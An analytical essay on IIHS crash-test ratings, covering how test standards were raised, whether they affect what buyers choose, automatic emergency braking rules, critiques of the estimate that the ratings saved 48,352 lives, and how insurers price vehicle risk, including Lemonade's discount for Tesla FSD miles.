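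IIHS began grading passenger-side protection in 2017. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars tested earned a good grade, and none had the structural failures seen in the earlier SUVs (IIHS, 2017). The most common remaining fault was inconsistent air bag protection for the head. The midsize cars were newer than the SUVs and of a different type, so the comparison doesn't prove that the prospect of a new test caused the improvement. Ford, however, had reinforced only the driver's side of the Escape for the 2017 model year, and in 2018 the Escape received a poor grade and showed the worst structural damage in its group, according to The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018).

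Studies of death rates in real crashes confirm that drivers were safer. But IIHS took five years after its first small overlap test to start grading the passenger side. It could do so only because it had bought cars, crashed them in a way its published test didn't require, and reported the results.

### Replacing tests that every car passes

A crash test becomes less useful as carmakers do better on it, so IIHS regularly retires tests or makes them harder. The dates and figures below come mainly from Schumacher et al. and Jalopnik.

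| Test | First version | How carmakers did | What IIHS did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head restraints | 1995; simulated rear impact added in 2004 | 3% good in 1995; almost all good by 2022 | Ended the test in 2022 |
| Side crash | 2003: a 3,300-pound barrier hits the car at 31 mph | About 20% good at first; about 90% by the 2012 model year | Switched in 2021 to a 4,200-pound barrier at 37 mph |
| Roof strength | 2009: a plate presses on the roof | Virtually all good by 2022 | Ended the test in 2022 |
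| Moderate overlap front | 1995: grades protection of the driver | Nearly all good by 2012 | Added a small dummy in the back seat in 2022 |

The moving barrier in the new side test has about 1.8 times as much energy as the old one, though it is only 1.19 times as fast. Energy rises with weight and with the square of speed, and the barrier is also 1.27 times as heavy (1.27 × 1.19² ≈ 1.8). Jalopnik gives the increase as 82%. IIHS made the test harder because the trucks and SUVs that hit other cars had become heavier.

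The roof test shows the risk of retiring a crash test. To earn a good grade, a roof had to withstand at least four times the vehicle's weight before it crushed by five inches, which for a 4,000-pound car means 16,000 pounds of force. Schumacher and colleagues say IIHS stopped the test partly because updated federal standards required something similar to a good grade. Elsewhere in the paper, they say the federal requirement fell in the low part of the marginal range. If the second statement is right, a carmaker could now build considerably weaker roofs without breaking the law or getting a lower grade.

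IIHS also raises its standards through two annual awards, Top Safety Pick and the more demanding Top Safety Pick+. For 2026, both require good grades in the small overlap, moderate overlap and side tests, and headlights rated at least acceptable on every version of the model. Both also require automatic braking for pedestrians as standard equipment, with at least an acceptable grade for the basic award and a good one for the "plus". The "plus" also requires at least an acceptable grade in a new test of braking for other vehicles. The main change to the basic award is that it now requires a good grade in the updated moderate overlap test, which covers back-seat protection. In 2025 an acceptable grade was enough.

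IIHS (2026) reports that 63 models had qualified for an award by March 2026, up from 48 a year earlier. No minivan qualified, and IIHS said that protecting people in the back seat remained a problem for many minivans. Carmakers sometimes fix such a problem partway through a model year. Hyundai changed the rear seat belt buckles on its Palisade SUV, and IIHS gives the "plus" award to Palisades built after November 2025 but no award to earlier ones.

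The awards don't compare cars of different sizes. IIHS's *2026 Top Safety Picks* warns that a small car with an award might protect its occupants less than a larger car without one. Crashing a car into a barrier simulates a collision with a vehicle of the same weight, but the difference in weight matters a great deal when a small car collides with a large one.

Leaving weight out makes the grades less accurate for an individual buyer, but it may be better for everyone else. Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, modelled what would happen if the award took weight into account. Buyers would choose heavier cars, which endanger people in lighter ones, and those people would then have a reason to buy heavier cars too. In the model, when the average car on the road is 100 pounds heavier, buyers make their next car 7 pounds heavier. Duong and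 Scott put the immediate cost in traffic deaths at up to $215 million. These results are simulated, and nobody has tried such a rating, but anyone who designs a safety grade has to choose whether it measures the customer's own risk or the risk to everyone.

### Why carmakers respond

IIHS has no legal power over carmakers. Its influence depends on other people using its grades, starting with buyers.

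Measuring how a safety award affects buyers is difficult because a car that does well in crash tests may also be better built or better looking. Duong and Scott addressed this by using yearly changes in the criteria for the Top Safety Pick award. The 2018 award, for example, required a minimum result on one test that hadn't counted toward the 2017 award. A model could therefore gain or lose the award without any change in its test results. Using new-car registrations in Texas from 2014 to 2019, and holding each model's test results constant, they estimated that the award raises demand for a model by about 11%. For the average model, that would raise market share from 0.6% to about 0.66%.

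That is a useful gain for a carmaker, though the estimate isn't precise. Duong and Scott also checked whether the criteria from other years appeared to affect sales, which they shouldn't. The results were mostly as expected but had wide margins of error. In a separate analysis of crashes, they report that the award cuts the chance of a death by 160%, which is impossible. The sales estimate uses different data, but the error is a reason for some caution.

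Carmakers feature the awards in their marketing, and Duong and Scott say their 11% figure includes the effect of promotion by dealers and advertisers as well as buyers' own reactions. Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, also counts IIHS results toward its overall car scores, according to Quartz, so the grades reach some buyers who never look them up.

IIHS has also surveyed dealers. The Volvo S60 did well in the first small overlap tests in August 2012. *Survey of Volvo dealers* found that dealers who gave sales figures reported selling 41% more S60s in the week after the announcement than in the week before, and 18% more Volvos overall. Cicchino (2013), *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales*, surveyed managers at 275 Subaru and 275 Jeep dealerships just after the Subaru Forester earned the top award and the Jeep Patriot received a poor grade.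 Forester sales rose 14%, while Patriot sales fell only 2%, according to IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings*.

These surveys are weak evidence because they rely on what dealers chose to report over short periods, and because the organisation that ran them wants its tests to matter. Taken at face value, they suggest that a good grade attracts customers but a poor one drives few away. If so, a carmaker would redesign a poorly rated model mainly to avoid missing out on sales its rivals are gaining.

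Reputation probably matters too. In the dealer surveys, a good result for one model seemed to help the whole brand. Truck trailers are a better example. They have a steel guard at the back to stop cars from sliding underneath, and IIHS created an award for strong guards. Only 1% of trailers sold in 2015 met the award's criteria, but more than two-thirds did by 2025, according to *Testimony by David Harkey* (2025). Trucking companies buy the trailers, but the guards protect people in other vehicles, so buyers' concern for their own safety can't explain much of this change. Trailer makers may have cared about their public image, or trucking companies may have worried about lawsuits. Harkey, the IIHS president, also told Congress that IIHS grades alone are driving improvements in headlights.

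Regulation usually comes later. Mashaw and Harfst's study of NHTSA's first fifty years, *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, found that the agency's newer rules mostly require technology that carmakers are already installing. For example, IIHS designed its side test partly to encourage side air bags, and in 2007 the government issued a tougher side-impact standard that carmakers met by installing them. A rating can therefore help determine what the law later requires. Mashaw and Harfst argue that waiting for the industry may have cost lives, as it did with air bags, and that many of the technologies might have become nearly universal without the rules.

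Insurance premiums fund IIHS but play no other part in these channels. A buyer may choose the car with the better grade without asking what it costs to insure, and a carmaker that fails to win an award doesn't pay more for insurance.

IIHS's later bumper tests support this reading. From about 2006, it measured the damage from low-speed bumps. Jalopnik reports that the repair bills outraged consumers but affected what they bought much less than the high-speed tests had. Carmakers saw little reason to improve their bumpers, and IIHS moved on. Insurers' direct financial interest in better bumpers wasn't enough without buyers who would choose cars on that basis.

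### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. IIHS began grading these systems in 2013. A technician drove each test car toward a dummy car at 12 and 25 mph, and the grade depended on how much the system slowed the test car.

In 2015 IIHS and NHTSA challenged the industry to make automatic braking standard, and the following year 20 carmakers voluntarily committed to installing it on at least 95% of their vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds by 2023, and to including vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds by 2026. All of them have done so, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). Stellantis, the last to finish, installed it on every heavier vehicle it built in the year to August 2026.

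The commitment set a low standard. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in either the 12 or the 25 mph test, or by 5 mph in both. It didn't have to avoid the collision or detect pedestrians. In a 2023 submission to NHTSA, IIHS acknowledged that the test conditions matched only a small proportion of police-reported rear-end crashes (reproduced in InsuranceNewsNet, *Insurance Institute for Highway Safety Issues Public Comment to DOT*, 2023).

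Even so, the systems prevent crashes. The IIHS submission cites evidence from both police reports and insurance claims. Cars from five manufacturers had fewer rear-end crashes if they had forward collision warning, the alert that usually accompanies automatic braking, although the difference was statistically significant for only three. HLDI found significant reductions in claims for damage to other people's property for four of six manufacturers.

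In a study of crashes with cyclists, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS compared Subarus that could brake for cyclists with Subarus that couldn't. Drivers who choose extra safety features may drive less or more cautiously, so counting crashes alone would mislead. Cicchino therefore measured crashes with cyclists against crashes in which another vehicle hit the Subaru from behind or from the side, which the feature shouldn't affect. The cars with the feature had 29% fewer crashes with cyclists travelling along the same line as the car. They had no fewer crashes with cyclists crossing in front, which Subaru hadn't designed the system to handle. If driver differences explained the result, both kinds of crash should have been less common.

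Other gaps match what the tests left out. Automatic braking for pedestrians reduces crashes overall but doesn't help when the car is turning, and turning cars account for 40% of the pedestrian crashes in police records. IIHS had tested only cars going straight. Its original vehicle test used only a dummy car, and cars with automatic braking were worse at avoiding trucks and motorcycles than at avoiding other cars. Trucks and motorcycles make up about 43% of the vehicles that cars strike in fatal rear-end crashes. In 2024 IIHS introduced a harder test at 31, 37 and 43 mph and added a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets. More than 77% of the 2026 models it had tested by March earned an acceptable or good grade.

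The federal rule is much more demanding than the 2016 commitment. Congress ordered it in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). New cars and light trucks must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimated that this would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The carmakers' trade association called the rule disastrous and challenged it in court in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

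On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says that 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in poor light in preliminary tests. Despite the title, the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule, and the public has 60 days after publication to comment on the proposal. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance that includes insurance companies, calls the delay unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) and points out that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking.

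That figure doesn't answer NHTSA's objection, since a car can have automatic braking and still fall far short of the rule. In 2023 IIHS expected nearly all new cars to meet the pedestrian requirements easily within about seven years. But in its own trials of six cars, only three avoided the dummy car every time at 43 mph, well below the 62 mph in the rule. NHTSA's case for delay also has a weakness, because 2025 models show what carmakers were building four years before the deadline, when they had no legal need to comply.

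Harkey argues that the voluntary commitment brought automatic braking into ordinary cars faster than regulation could have. The dates support this, since nearly all light vehicles had it before the government issued its rule. But carmakers agreed to a standard that most of them could meet cheaply, and they are still fighting the government's rule, which would require their cars to stop in time at highway speeds.

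## How many deaths the crash ratings prevented

In June 2026, IIHS published an estimate by Schumacher and colleagues that its older crashworthiness tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024, excluding the effect of automatic braking. They valued those lives at $538 billion, with a range of $323 billion to $753 billion. The middle figure is about 897 times what insurers paid in.

There is good evidence that people survive crashes more often in better-rated cars. It is much less certain how much of the improvement in cars came from the ratings, and the calculation depends on an assumption about that share.

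### The calculation

Schumacher and colleagues estimated how many more people would have died if the share of cars with a good grade had never risen. For each test, they started with what they call effectiveness, which is how much lower the death rate per registered vehicle is in good-rated cars than in cars with any lower grade. If 53 people die per million good-rated cars and 100 per million of the others, effectiveness is 0.47. They then used this formula for each year:

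lives saved = F × E × (Gt − G0) / (1 − E × Gt)

F is the number of deaths that year in the kind of crash the test represents, and E is effectiveness. G0 and Gt are the shares of rated vehicles graded good at the start and in that year.

Suppose 1,000 people die in side crashes in a year when 90% of cars are rated good, up from 20% at the start, and E is 0.47. All of these numbers except E are invented. If no cars had been rated good, about 1,733 people would have died (1,000 / (1 − 0.47 × 0.9)). If 20% had still been rated good, about 1,570 would have died (1,733 × (1 − 0.47 × 0.2)). Subtracting the 1,000 actual deaths gives about 570 lives saved.

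| Test | Lives saved, belted | Effectiveness, belted | Lives saved, unbelted | Effectiveness, unbelted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap front | 7,831 | 0.19 | 17,089 | 0.44 |
| Small overlap front, driver's side | 2,015 | 0.20 | 1,577 | 0.25 |
| Small overlap front, passenger's side | 39 | 0.03 | 146 | 0.16 |
| Side | 11,311 | 0.47 | 6,913 | 0.58 |
| Roof strength | 265 | 0.19 | 1,167 | 0.36 |

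The moderate overlap test, the oldest of the five, accounts for just over half of the total, and the side test for most of the rest. About 56% of the people in the table weren't wearing seat belts.

Schumacher and colleagues tried to keep other safety features from distorting the result. They included only vehicles with frontal air bags and, from the 2008 model year, only those that also had side air bags and electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Dropping these limits or changing their dates gave totals between 50,349 and 55,149. They chose the middle version, 52,937, and then calculated belted and unbelted deaths separately, which lowered the total to 48,352.

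The paper separated belted and unbelted occupants because people in lower-rated cars were less likely to wear belts, but this probably doesn't correct for that difference. Registration records don't show belt use, so the method as described divides unbelted deaths by all registered cars. If two models were equally safe, but 10% of occupants were unbelted in one and 20% in the other, the first would have half as many unbelted deaths per registered car. The calculation would treat that as an effectiveness of 0.5, and it would make the figure for belted occupants too low. Adding the two groups back together gives roughly the original total, minus the deaths for which belt use was unknown. Those exclusions may explain most of the drop from 52,937 to 48,352.

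### Survival in better-rated cars

Earlier studies by IIHS researchers compared cars more carefully. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (Farmer, 2005) examined fatal crashes between two similar vehicles, one rated good in the moderate overlap test and the other rated poor. In head-on crashes, the driver of the good-rated vehicle had about 74% lower odds of dying (confidence interval 28% to 91%). IIHS publicised that figure in *Test performance predicts outcomes in real world crashes*.

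For two-vehicle crashes of all kinds, the odds were 34% lower, but this result was not statistically significant, with an interval from 65% lower to 22% higher. (Schumacher and colleagues print the limits as −0.22% and 0.65%, apparently by mistake.) A larger benefit in head-on crashes makes sense because the test imitates them. But the 2026 estimate covers many kinds of frontal impact, and Schumacher and colleagues accept that the 34% figure is the closer comparison. The evidence is therefore fairly uncertain for the test credited with saving the most lives.

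The evidence for the side test is better. Teoh and Lund, in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* (2011), divided the number of drivers killed in left-side crashes by the number involved in them, which removes most of the effect of some cars crashing more often than others. All the vehicles had side air bags for the head and torso, so the air bags alone couldn't explain the differences between grades. After adjusting for driver age and sex and for vehicle type and weight, they found that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 70% less likely to die in these crashes than drivers of poor-rated ones.

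The adjustments didn't change much, since the reduction was 76% without them. Nearly all of the difference came from adjusting for vehicle type and weight, rather than driver age and sex. Schumacher and colleagues don't adjust their own figures for any of these factors, but they argue that their results are close to those of studies that do. The small effect of the adjustments here supports their argument.

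The side-test results support that defence. Teoh and Lund's 70% compares cars rated good with cars rated poor, whereas the 2026 estimate compares cars rated good with all others. Combining the three lower grades in Teoh and Lund's data, weighted by the number of crashes in each, gives a reduction of about 46%. Schumacher and colleagues estimate 47% for belted occupants and 58% for unbelted ones.

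It doesn't hold up for the small overlap test. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, made similar adjustments and found drivers of good-rated vehicles only 12% less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11% for acceptable vehicles and a statistically insignificant 5% for marginal ones. Good cars were barely safer than acceptable ones, so their advantage over all lower-rated cars combined must have been less than 12%. Schumacher and colleagues use 20% and 25%, which they describe as slightly higher but which are at least two-thirds higher. The driver's-side test, however, contributes only about 7% of the total lives saved.

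Teoh and Lund's data also suggest that death rates per registered vehicle, the measure behind the 2026 estimate, may overstate the effect of crash ratings. Vehicles rated good in the side test had 68% fewer deaths among people sitting on the struck side than vehicles rated poor. But they also had 57% fewer deaths in frontal crashes and 65% fewer in rear crashes, which the side test doesn't represent. Good-rated vehicles may have had more careful drivers, or equipment that helped them avoid crashes. If such causes explained the whole difference in frontal deaths and reduced struck-side deaths by the same proportion, the side grade would explain a reduction of only about 26% in struck-side deaths.

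That is probably too pessimistic. Teoh and Lund reply that a stronger cabin helps in many kinds of crash, and that deaths in the other kinds didn't fall as steadily from one grade to the next. Their results per crash were also close to their results per registered vehicle, which suggests that differences in how often the cars crashed mattered little. The grade for the car's structure predicted survival better than the dummy's injury readings did. Mueller describes a later analysis by Teoh and Arbelaez (2019), in which better measurements in the side test were associated with lower death risk even when they didn't move a car into a higher grade. Careful driving is unlikely to explain that pattern, because careful drivers would have had to sort themselves closely by how far a door pillar bends.

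### What carmakers would have done anyway

To mark thirty years of ratings, IIHS crashed a 1996 Chevrolet Blazer into a 2026 one. The impact pushed the older car's dashboard and steering column into the dummy's lap, while the newer car's cabin stayed intact. IIHS (2026) presents this crash alongside the lives-saved figure, but it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because cars also improved for other reasons, including federal rules, cheaper air bags and competition between manufacturers.

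The formula has the same weakness. It assumes that without the ratings, the share of good cars would have stayed at its starting level, for as long as 25 years in the case of the moderate overlap test, so it attributes the entire rise to the ratings. In the invented example, if the share would have reached 55% without the ratings, they would have saved 285 people instead of 570. If half of every year's improvement would have happened anyway, the total falls from 48,352 to about 24,000.

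Carmakers were already making cars safer in side crashes years before IIHS had a side test. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane 2015), a NHTSA report, estimates that stronger structures and padding cut the risk of death for people on the struck side, when another vehicle hit their car, by 17% in four-door cars and 33% in two-door cars, compared with models from the early 1980s. Carmakers made some of these changes voluntarily and others to meet a federal standard phased in from 1994 to 1997.

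The share of tested vehicles with a good side grade rose from 17% in 2003 to 100% in 2010, but the IIHS test was not the only pressure on carmakers during this period. Teoh and Lund note that carmakers had also committed to fitting side air bags with head protection, because SUVs were so dangerous to the people in the cars they hit. In 2004 NHTSA proposed a tougher side-impact standard, which it issued in 2007. No vehicle earned a good grade without head-protecting side air bags, so anything that encouraged carmakers to install them also raised the share of good grades. Some cars with these air bags still got a poor grade, which suggests that the IIHS test required structural changes as well.

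For frontal crashes, one rival explanation is the government's full-width test. Kahane (1994), in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, compared cars' results in that test with the deaths of belted drivers, adjusting for vehicle weight and the drivers' age and sex. Drivers of cars with better results had a lower risk of death, so a carmaker that designed only for the government test would probably have saved some lives too.

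Schumacher and colleagues' main answer is the timing of the tests. Carmakers tend to make most of their improvements in the first few years of a new test. The government's frontal and side tests were both several years old when IIHS introduced its own, so carmakers should already have made most of their changes in response to them. When the government added a side crash into a pole for 2012 models, about 90% of rated vehicles already had a good IIHS side grade. Schumacher and colleagues also note that IIHS, unlike the government, grades intrusion into the passenger compartment.

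The dates are a reasonable argument that the US government's tests were not the main cause. But Schumacher and colleagues don't discuss tests abroad, and the European New Car Assessment Program also crashes cars into a barrier that covers part of the front. A carmaker that sells the same model in Europe and America had a reason to strengthen it even without IIHS. This matters most for the moderate overlap test, which accounts for half the lives saved.

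After IIHS introduced the small overlap test, carmakers reinforced cars on the driver's side only. This is the clearest sign that they respond to IIHS in particular, since a general trend toward stronger cars would almost certainly have strengthened the passenger side too. But that test accounts for a small part of the total deaths prevented.

Some omissions make the estimate too low. Schumacher and colleagues couldn't count improvements to vehicles that IIHS never rated, and they left out grades for headlights, seat belt reminders and crash prevention. They also limited much of the analysis to cars with side air bags, which may have excluded lives saved because the side test led automakers to install those air bags. However, they acknowledge that the air bags improved over the years, and the calculation doesn't separate those improvements from the effect of the ratings, which could make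 the estimate too high. A figure in the low tens of thousands seems easier to defend than 48,352, but the available data aren't enough to determine how much lower the true number is.

### Why NHTSA credits the lives to other causes

NHTSA says in *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* that its standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019. In the agency's 2024 study, Kahane and Simons estimated that the standards saved 40,348 lives in 2019 alone, about half of them through seat belts. According to Schumacher and colleagues, the study did not attribute a specific number of lives saved to any testing programme, except for the first few years of the government's own ratings.

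NHTSA was avoiding double counting. It counts the lives saved by each technology, and it starts by comparing cars of the same model built just before and just after they received that technology, as Kahane explains in a conference paper. For example, the 2015 report estimates that side air bags covering both the window area and the torso reduce deaths on the struck side by about 31%. NHTSA can't credit those lives to air bags and also to a crash test that persuaded carmakers to fit the air bags.

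NHTSA's 2015 report lists IIHS's offset tests as partially evaluated and both IIHS's and the government's side tests as not evaluated, so it doesn't show that crash ratings saved no lives. In the same report, Kahane says that federal standards, the government's ratings and IIHS's tests all prompted or encouraged side air bags. Adding IIHS's 48,352 lives saved to NHTSA's 860,000 would probably count many of the same people twice.

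NHTSA also credits its own rules generously. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) divides each technology's benefits between carmakers' voluntary choices and the federal standard. It fixes the voluntary share at the percentage of vehicles that already met the standard in the last model year before NHTSA proposed it. If 30% of cars complied in that year and all of them did two years later, the analysis credits the standard with the other 70%.

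If a carmaker first installed side air bags in 2006 because it wanted a good grade from IIHS, this rule would count them as a response to NHTSA's tougher side-impact standard, because NHTSA had proposed the standard in May 2004. IIHS's formula would credit the same car to the ratings. Each organisation's staff assume that the market would have stayed as it was when their employer stepped in, and they credit their employer with the changes that followed.

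A better test would need carmakers that faced only the federal rules or only the ratings. The American market has few, since nearly every popular model faced both.

### What insurers get back

Schumacher and colleagues calculated the $538 billion by multiplying the number of lives saved each year by the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, which is the amount society would be willing to pay for safety improvements that prevent one death. The total does not measure money that insurers saved. The value of a statistical life rose from $2.7 million in 1999 to $13.7 million in 2024, partly because the department revised its guidance. The average across the whole estimate is about $11 million per life. The range of $323 billion to $753 billion comes from lowering and raising this value by 40%, and does not account for uncertainty about the number of lives saved.

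The ratio of 897 to 1 also compares the benefit only with insurers' contributions. Carmakers had to design and build the stronger cars, and buyers paid for them. NHTSA does count such costs. Simons and colleagues estimate that by 2019 the average new passenger car carried $2,428 worth of safety equipment, weighing 239 pounds, that was linked to federal standards and went beyond what was standard in 1965. Including the cost of the extra fuel, they put benefits in 2019 at 23 times costs. That is still an excellent return, and a more realistic guide to what society gains from each dollar spent on safer cars.

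An insurer's return on crash testing depends on how much it saves on claims. The $538 billion excludes medical, legal and insurance costs, and Schumacher and colleagues don't estimate how much insurers saved. Simons and colleagues value the benefits of vehicle safety technology since 1968 at $17.3 trillion when they include lost quality of life, but at $3.7 trillion when they count only economic costs such as medical care, lost work and property damage. Insurers bear only part of those economic costs, and a prevented death can even raise an insurer's costs if the survivor needs years of treatment.

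Still, the contributions were small enough that insurers may well have come out ahead. IIHS says its members contributed $600 million over the same 26 years as the estimate, or about $23 million a year for the whole industry. That is roughly $12,400 for each of the estimated 48,352 lives saved. If the ratings saved only a tenth as many people, insurers would have had to avoid about $124,000 in claims per life saved to break even. Stronger cars also prevent nonfatal injuries, and the savings on those claims count too.

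Policyholders also gain, because they bear some of the cost of other people's crashes. A NHTSA study of crash costs in 2019, described in eDriving's *New report says traffic crashes cost America $340 billion in 2019*, found that people not directly involved in crashes pay roughly three-quarters of the cost, mainly through insurance premiums, taxes and congestion. But insurers don't collect the $11 million at which society values a life, so the 897-fold return can't be their financial reason for funding IIHS. They gain financially only if the tests reduce their claims by more than their share of the tests' modest cost. If crash deaths and injuries had cost insurers very little, the tests could have saved just as many lives without giving insurers a financial reason to fund them.

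## What loss data and insurance prices tell buyers and carmakers

Crash tests measure what happens to a dummy in a laboratory. Insurers also know what happens to the cars their customers drive, and they set premiums accordingly. If buyers chose cars that were cheap to insure, carmakers would have a reason to make cars that produce fewer and smaller claims, even without published crash-test grades.

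### How HLDI measures losses

HLDI analyses claims separately under six coverages: collision, comprehensive, property damage liability, bodily injury liability, personal injury protection and medical payments. A vehicle model can do well under one and badly under another. For example, a heavy pickup might protect the people inside it but do a lot of damage to whatever it hits.

The basic unit of loss data is the insured vehicle-year, which is one vehicle insured for a year or two vehicles insured for six months each. Claim frequency is the number of claims per insured vehicle-year, usually quoted per 100 vehicle-years. Claim severity is the average payment per claim. Multiplying the two gives the loss per insured vehicle-year.

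In an invented example, one model produces 6 claims a year per 100 vehicles, at an average of $5,000 each. The loss is 0.06 × $5,000 = $300 per vehicle. A second model has sensors that help it avoid crashes, so it produces only 5 claims per 100 vehicles. But the sensors are expensive to replace, which raises the average claim to $6,500 and the loss to 0.05 × $6,500 = $325. With the same expenses and profit margin as in the earlier premium example, the first model would cost about $413 a year to insure and the second about $444, even though the second crashes less. Cutting claims by a sixth saves the insurer money only if the average claim rises by less than a fifth, in this case to less than $6,000.

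Raw losses would mislead buyers, because some models attract riskier drivers. A model bought mostly by 20-year-olds in crowded cities will have a lot of claims even if its design is good. HLDI therefore adjusts its results for factors such as the driver's age and where the owner keeps the car, and it publishes each model's result on a scale where 100 is average. The adjustment can't account for differences that insurers don't record, such as how patient a driver is in traffic.

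Even so, the data have corrected some common beliefs. According to IIHS, one of HLDI's first findings was that smaller cars had higher collision losses than larger ones. Many people had assumed the opposite because small cars were easier to steer out of trouble. HLDI later found that cars with electronic stability control had collision losses 15% to 17% lower. IIHS credits that result, along with its own research, with persuading more carmakers to install the feature before the government required it. Here claims data influenced design as published evidence that a technology worked, and no lower premium was needed.

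### What a premium leaves out

Insurers, not HLDI, set premiums. Logue (2015) explains in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* that insurers have their own claims records and also pool data through organisations called rating bureaus. Insurers charge more for models that are more likely to crash, cost more to repair or do more harm to others. Logue compares these premiums to a carbon tax. Someone who chooses a riskier car pays for the expected damage, so some buyers will choose a safer one.

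The comparison works only to the extent that premiums reflect the damage, but they reflect what the insurer expects to pay. Most drivers buy liability limits far below the potential damages in a serious crash, according to Baker and Swedloff. If a policy pays at most $50,000 for killing someone, and society values preventing that death at about $11 million, the insurer has to price in less than half a percent of the harm. A car that is unusually deadly to pedestrians might therefore cost barely more to insure than one that often causes minor damage to other cars.

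Motorcycles are an extreme case. Per mile, American motorcyclists die nearly 27 times as often as people in cars, yet motorcycle insurance costs about half as much as car insurance. Motorcycles are cheap to repair and do little damage to other vehicles, which saves insurers more than the extra deaths cost them. Part of the price gap may be because riders cover fewer miles a year, but even if they rode only a tenth as far as car drivers drove, their yearly risk of death would still be about 2.7 times as high.

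A low premium means that a vehicle costs insurers little. The vehicle may also be safe, but a buyer would need HLDI's injury results or a crash rating to find out.

### Whether premiums change which cars people buy

Baker and Swedloff found little econometric research on the effects of insurance pricing, but they expected higher prices to matter because insurance is a noticeable part of the cost of owning a car.

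The studies they cite give that expectation some support. One lists insurance costs as an important factor in which vehicles teenagers drive. In another, older drivers considered long-term costs, including insurance and fuel, when choosing a car. But people's reports that they considered a cost are weak evidence, because they don't show how many would have bought something else if the premium had been $50 higher.

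There is better evidence that prices affect driving. Baker and Swedloff cite one study in which accident rates fell after the introduction of a system that lowers premiums after claim-free years and raises them after claims. Another found that accident rates rise when regulators hold premiums down. Both effects depend on policyholders, who can drive more carefully or drive less, and neither requires carmakers to change anything.

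A difference in insurance prices rewards a carmaker only if it changes which cars people buy. Suppose the maker of the second model in the invented example could cut its average claim from $6,500 to $6,000 by spending $100 per car on sensors that are easier to replace. Its customers would save about $31 a year on insurance and recover the $100 in a little over three years. But the carmaker would gain nothing unless buyers compared insurance quotes before choosing a car and noticed the $31 difference. Those quotes would depend mostly on the buyers' own age, address and driving record.

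Baker and Swedloff think discounts for safety features have a larger effect than other price differences because buyers value safety for its own sake. This is plausible, but it also makes it hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the price. If someone pays for automatic braking mainly to avoid being hurt, the discount may have been little more than a sign that the feature works.

Companies that run large fleets watch costs more closely, but even they have limited reason to respond. If a taxi company spends $2 a mile to run its cars and 10 cents of that is insurance, the insurance savings from eliminating every crash would be at most 5% of its total costs. A company trying to expand quickly might reasonably focus on the other 95%.

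### What crash avoidance features do to claims

Insurers now have to price cars that do some of the driving. *Autonomous Vehicle Technology and the Insurance Impact* (Odom, 2025), a paper for the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), reproduces results that IIHS and HLDI compiled in July 2023. The table gives the results for three features.

| Feature | Crashes of the kind it targets | Claims for damage to other vehicles | Claims for injuries to people in other vehicles |
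|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | 50% fewer front-to-rear crashes | 14% fewer | 24% fewer |
| Blind spot detection | 14% fewer lane-change crashes | 7% fewer | 8% fewer |
| Rear automatic braking | 78% fewer backing crashes, when combined with a camera and parking sensors | 29% fewer | Not listed |

Automatic braking halves front-to-rear crashes but reduces liability claims by much less, because a claim can come from any kind of crash, including many that braking does nothing to prevent. For example, the driver might pull out of a side street in front of someone.

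The effect on a premium is smaller still. Suppose an insurer expects to pay $900 a year per car: $150 for damage to other vehicles, $150 for injuries to the people in them, and $600 for everything else. If automatic braking cut the first by 14% and the second by 24%, and changed nothing else, expected claims would fall by $57, or about 6%. More expensive repairs to the insured car could offset part of that saving. A correctly priced discount for a feature that prevents half of all rear-end crashes might therefore be too small for the car's owner to notice.

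The figures don't support Odom's broader claim that these systems reduce accidents regardless of the type of technology. They cover automatic braking, warnings and cameras, but not partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver keeps watch. In 2024, IIHS and HLDI reported finding little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes beyond those that the crash avoidance features in the same cars already prevent. Odom also writes that drivers might trust the technology too much, and that some crashes might happen that an attentive human would have avoided.

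NAMIC's members write 48% of US automobile insurance. In July 2026 the association said that insurers need credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before they can price automated miles differently from human-driven ones (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). Getting this data is also a problem. Odom describes unresolved disputes over whether the information a car records belongs to its owner, driver, manufacturer or even the government, and whether insurers may use it.

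### Lemonade's discount for Tesla drivers

In January 2026, one US insurer, Lemonade, began charging Tesla owners in Arizona less for miles driven with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software switched on. Despite its name, FSD only partly automates driving, so the driver must keep supervising it. Lemonade extended the offer to Oregon in February, and Lemonade (2026) later told investors about launches in Colorado and Indiana.

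Lemonade charges a base rate plus a few cents per mile, and takes 50% off the per-mile rate for miles driven with FSD. With the owner's permission, the car reports which miles those were. Coverage is the same whether or not FSD is on.

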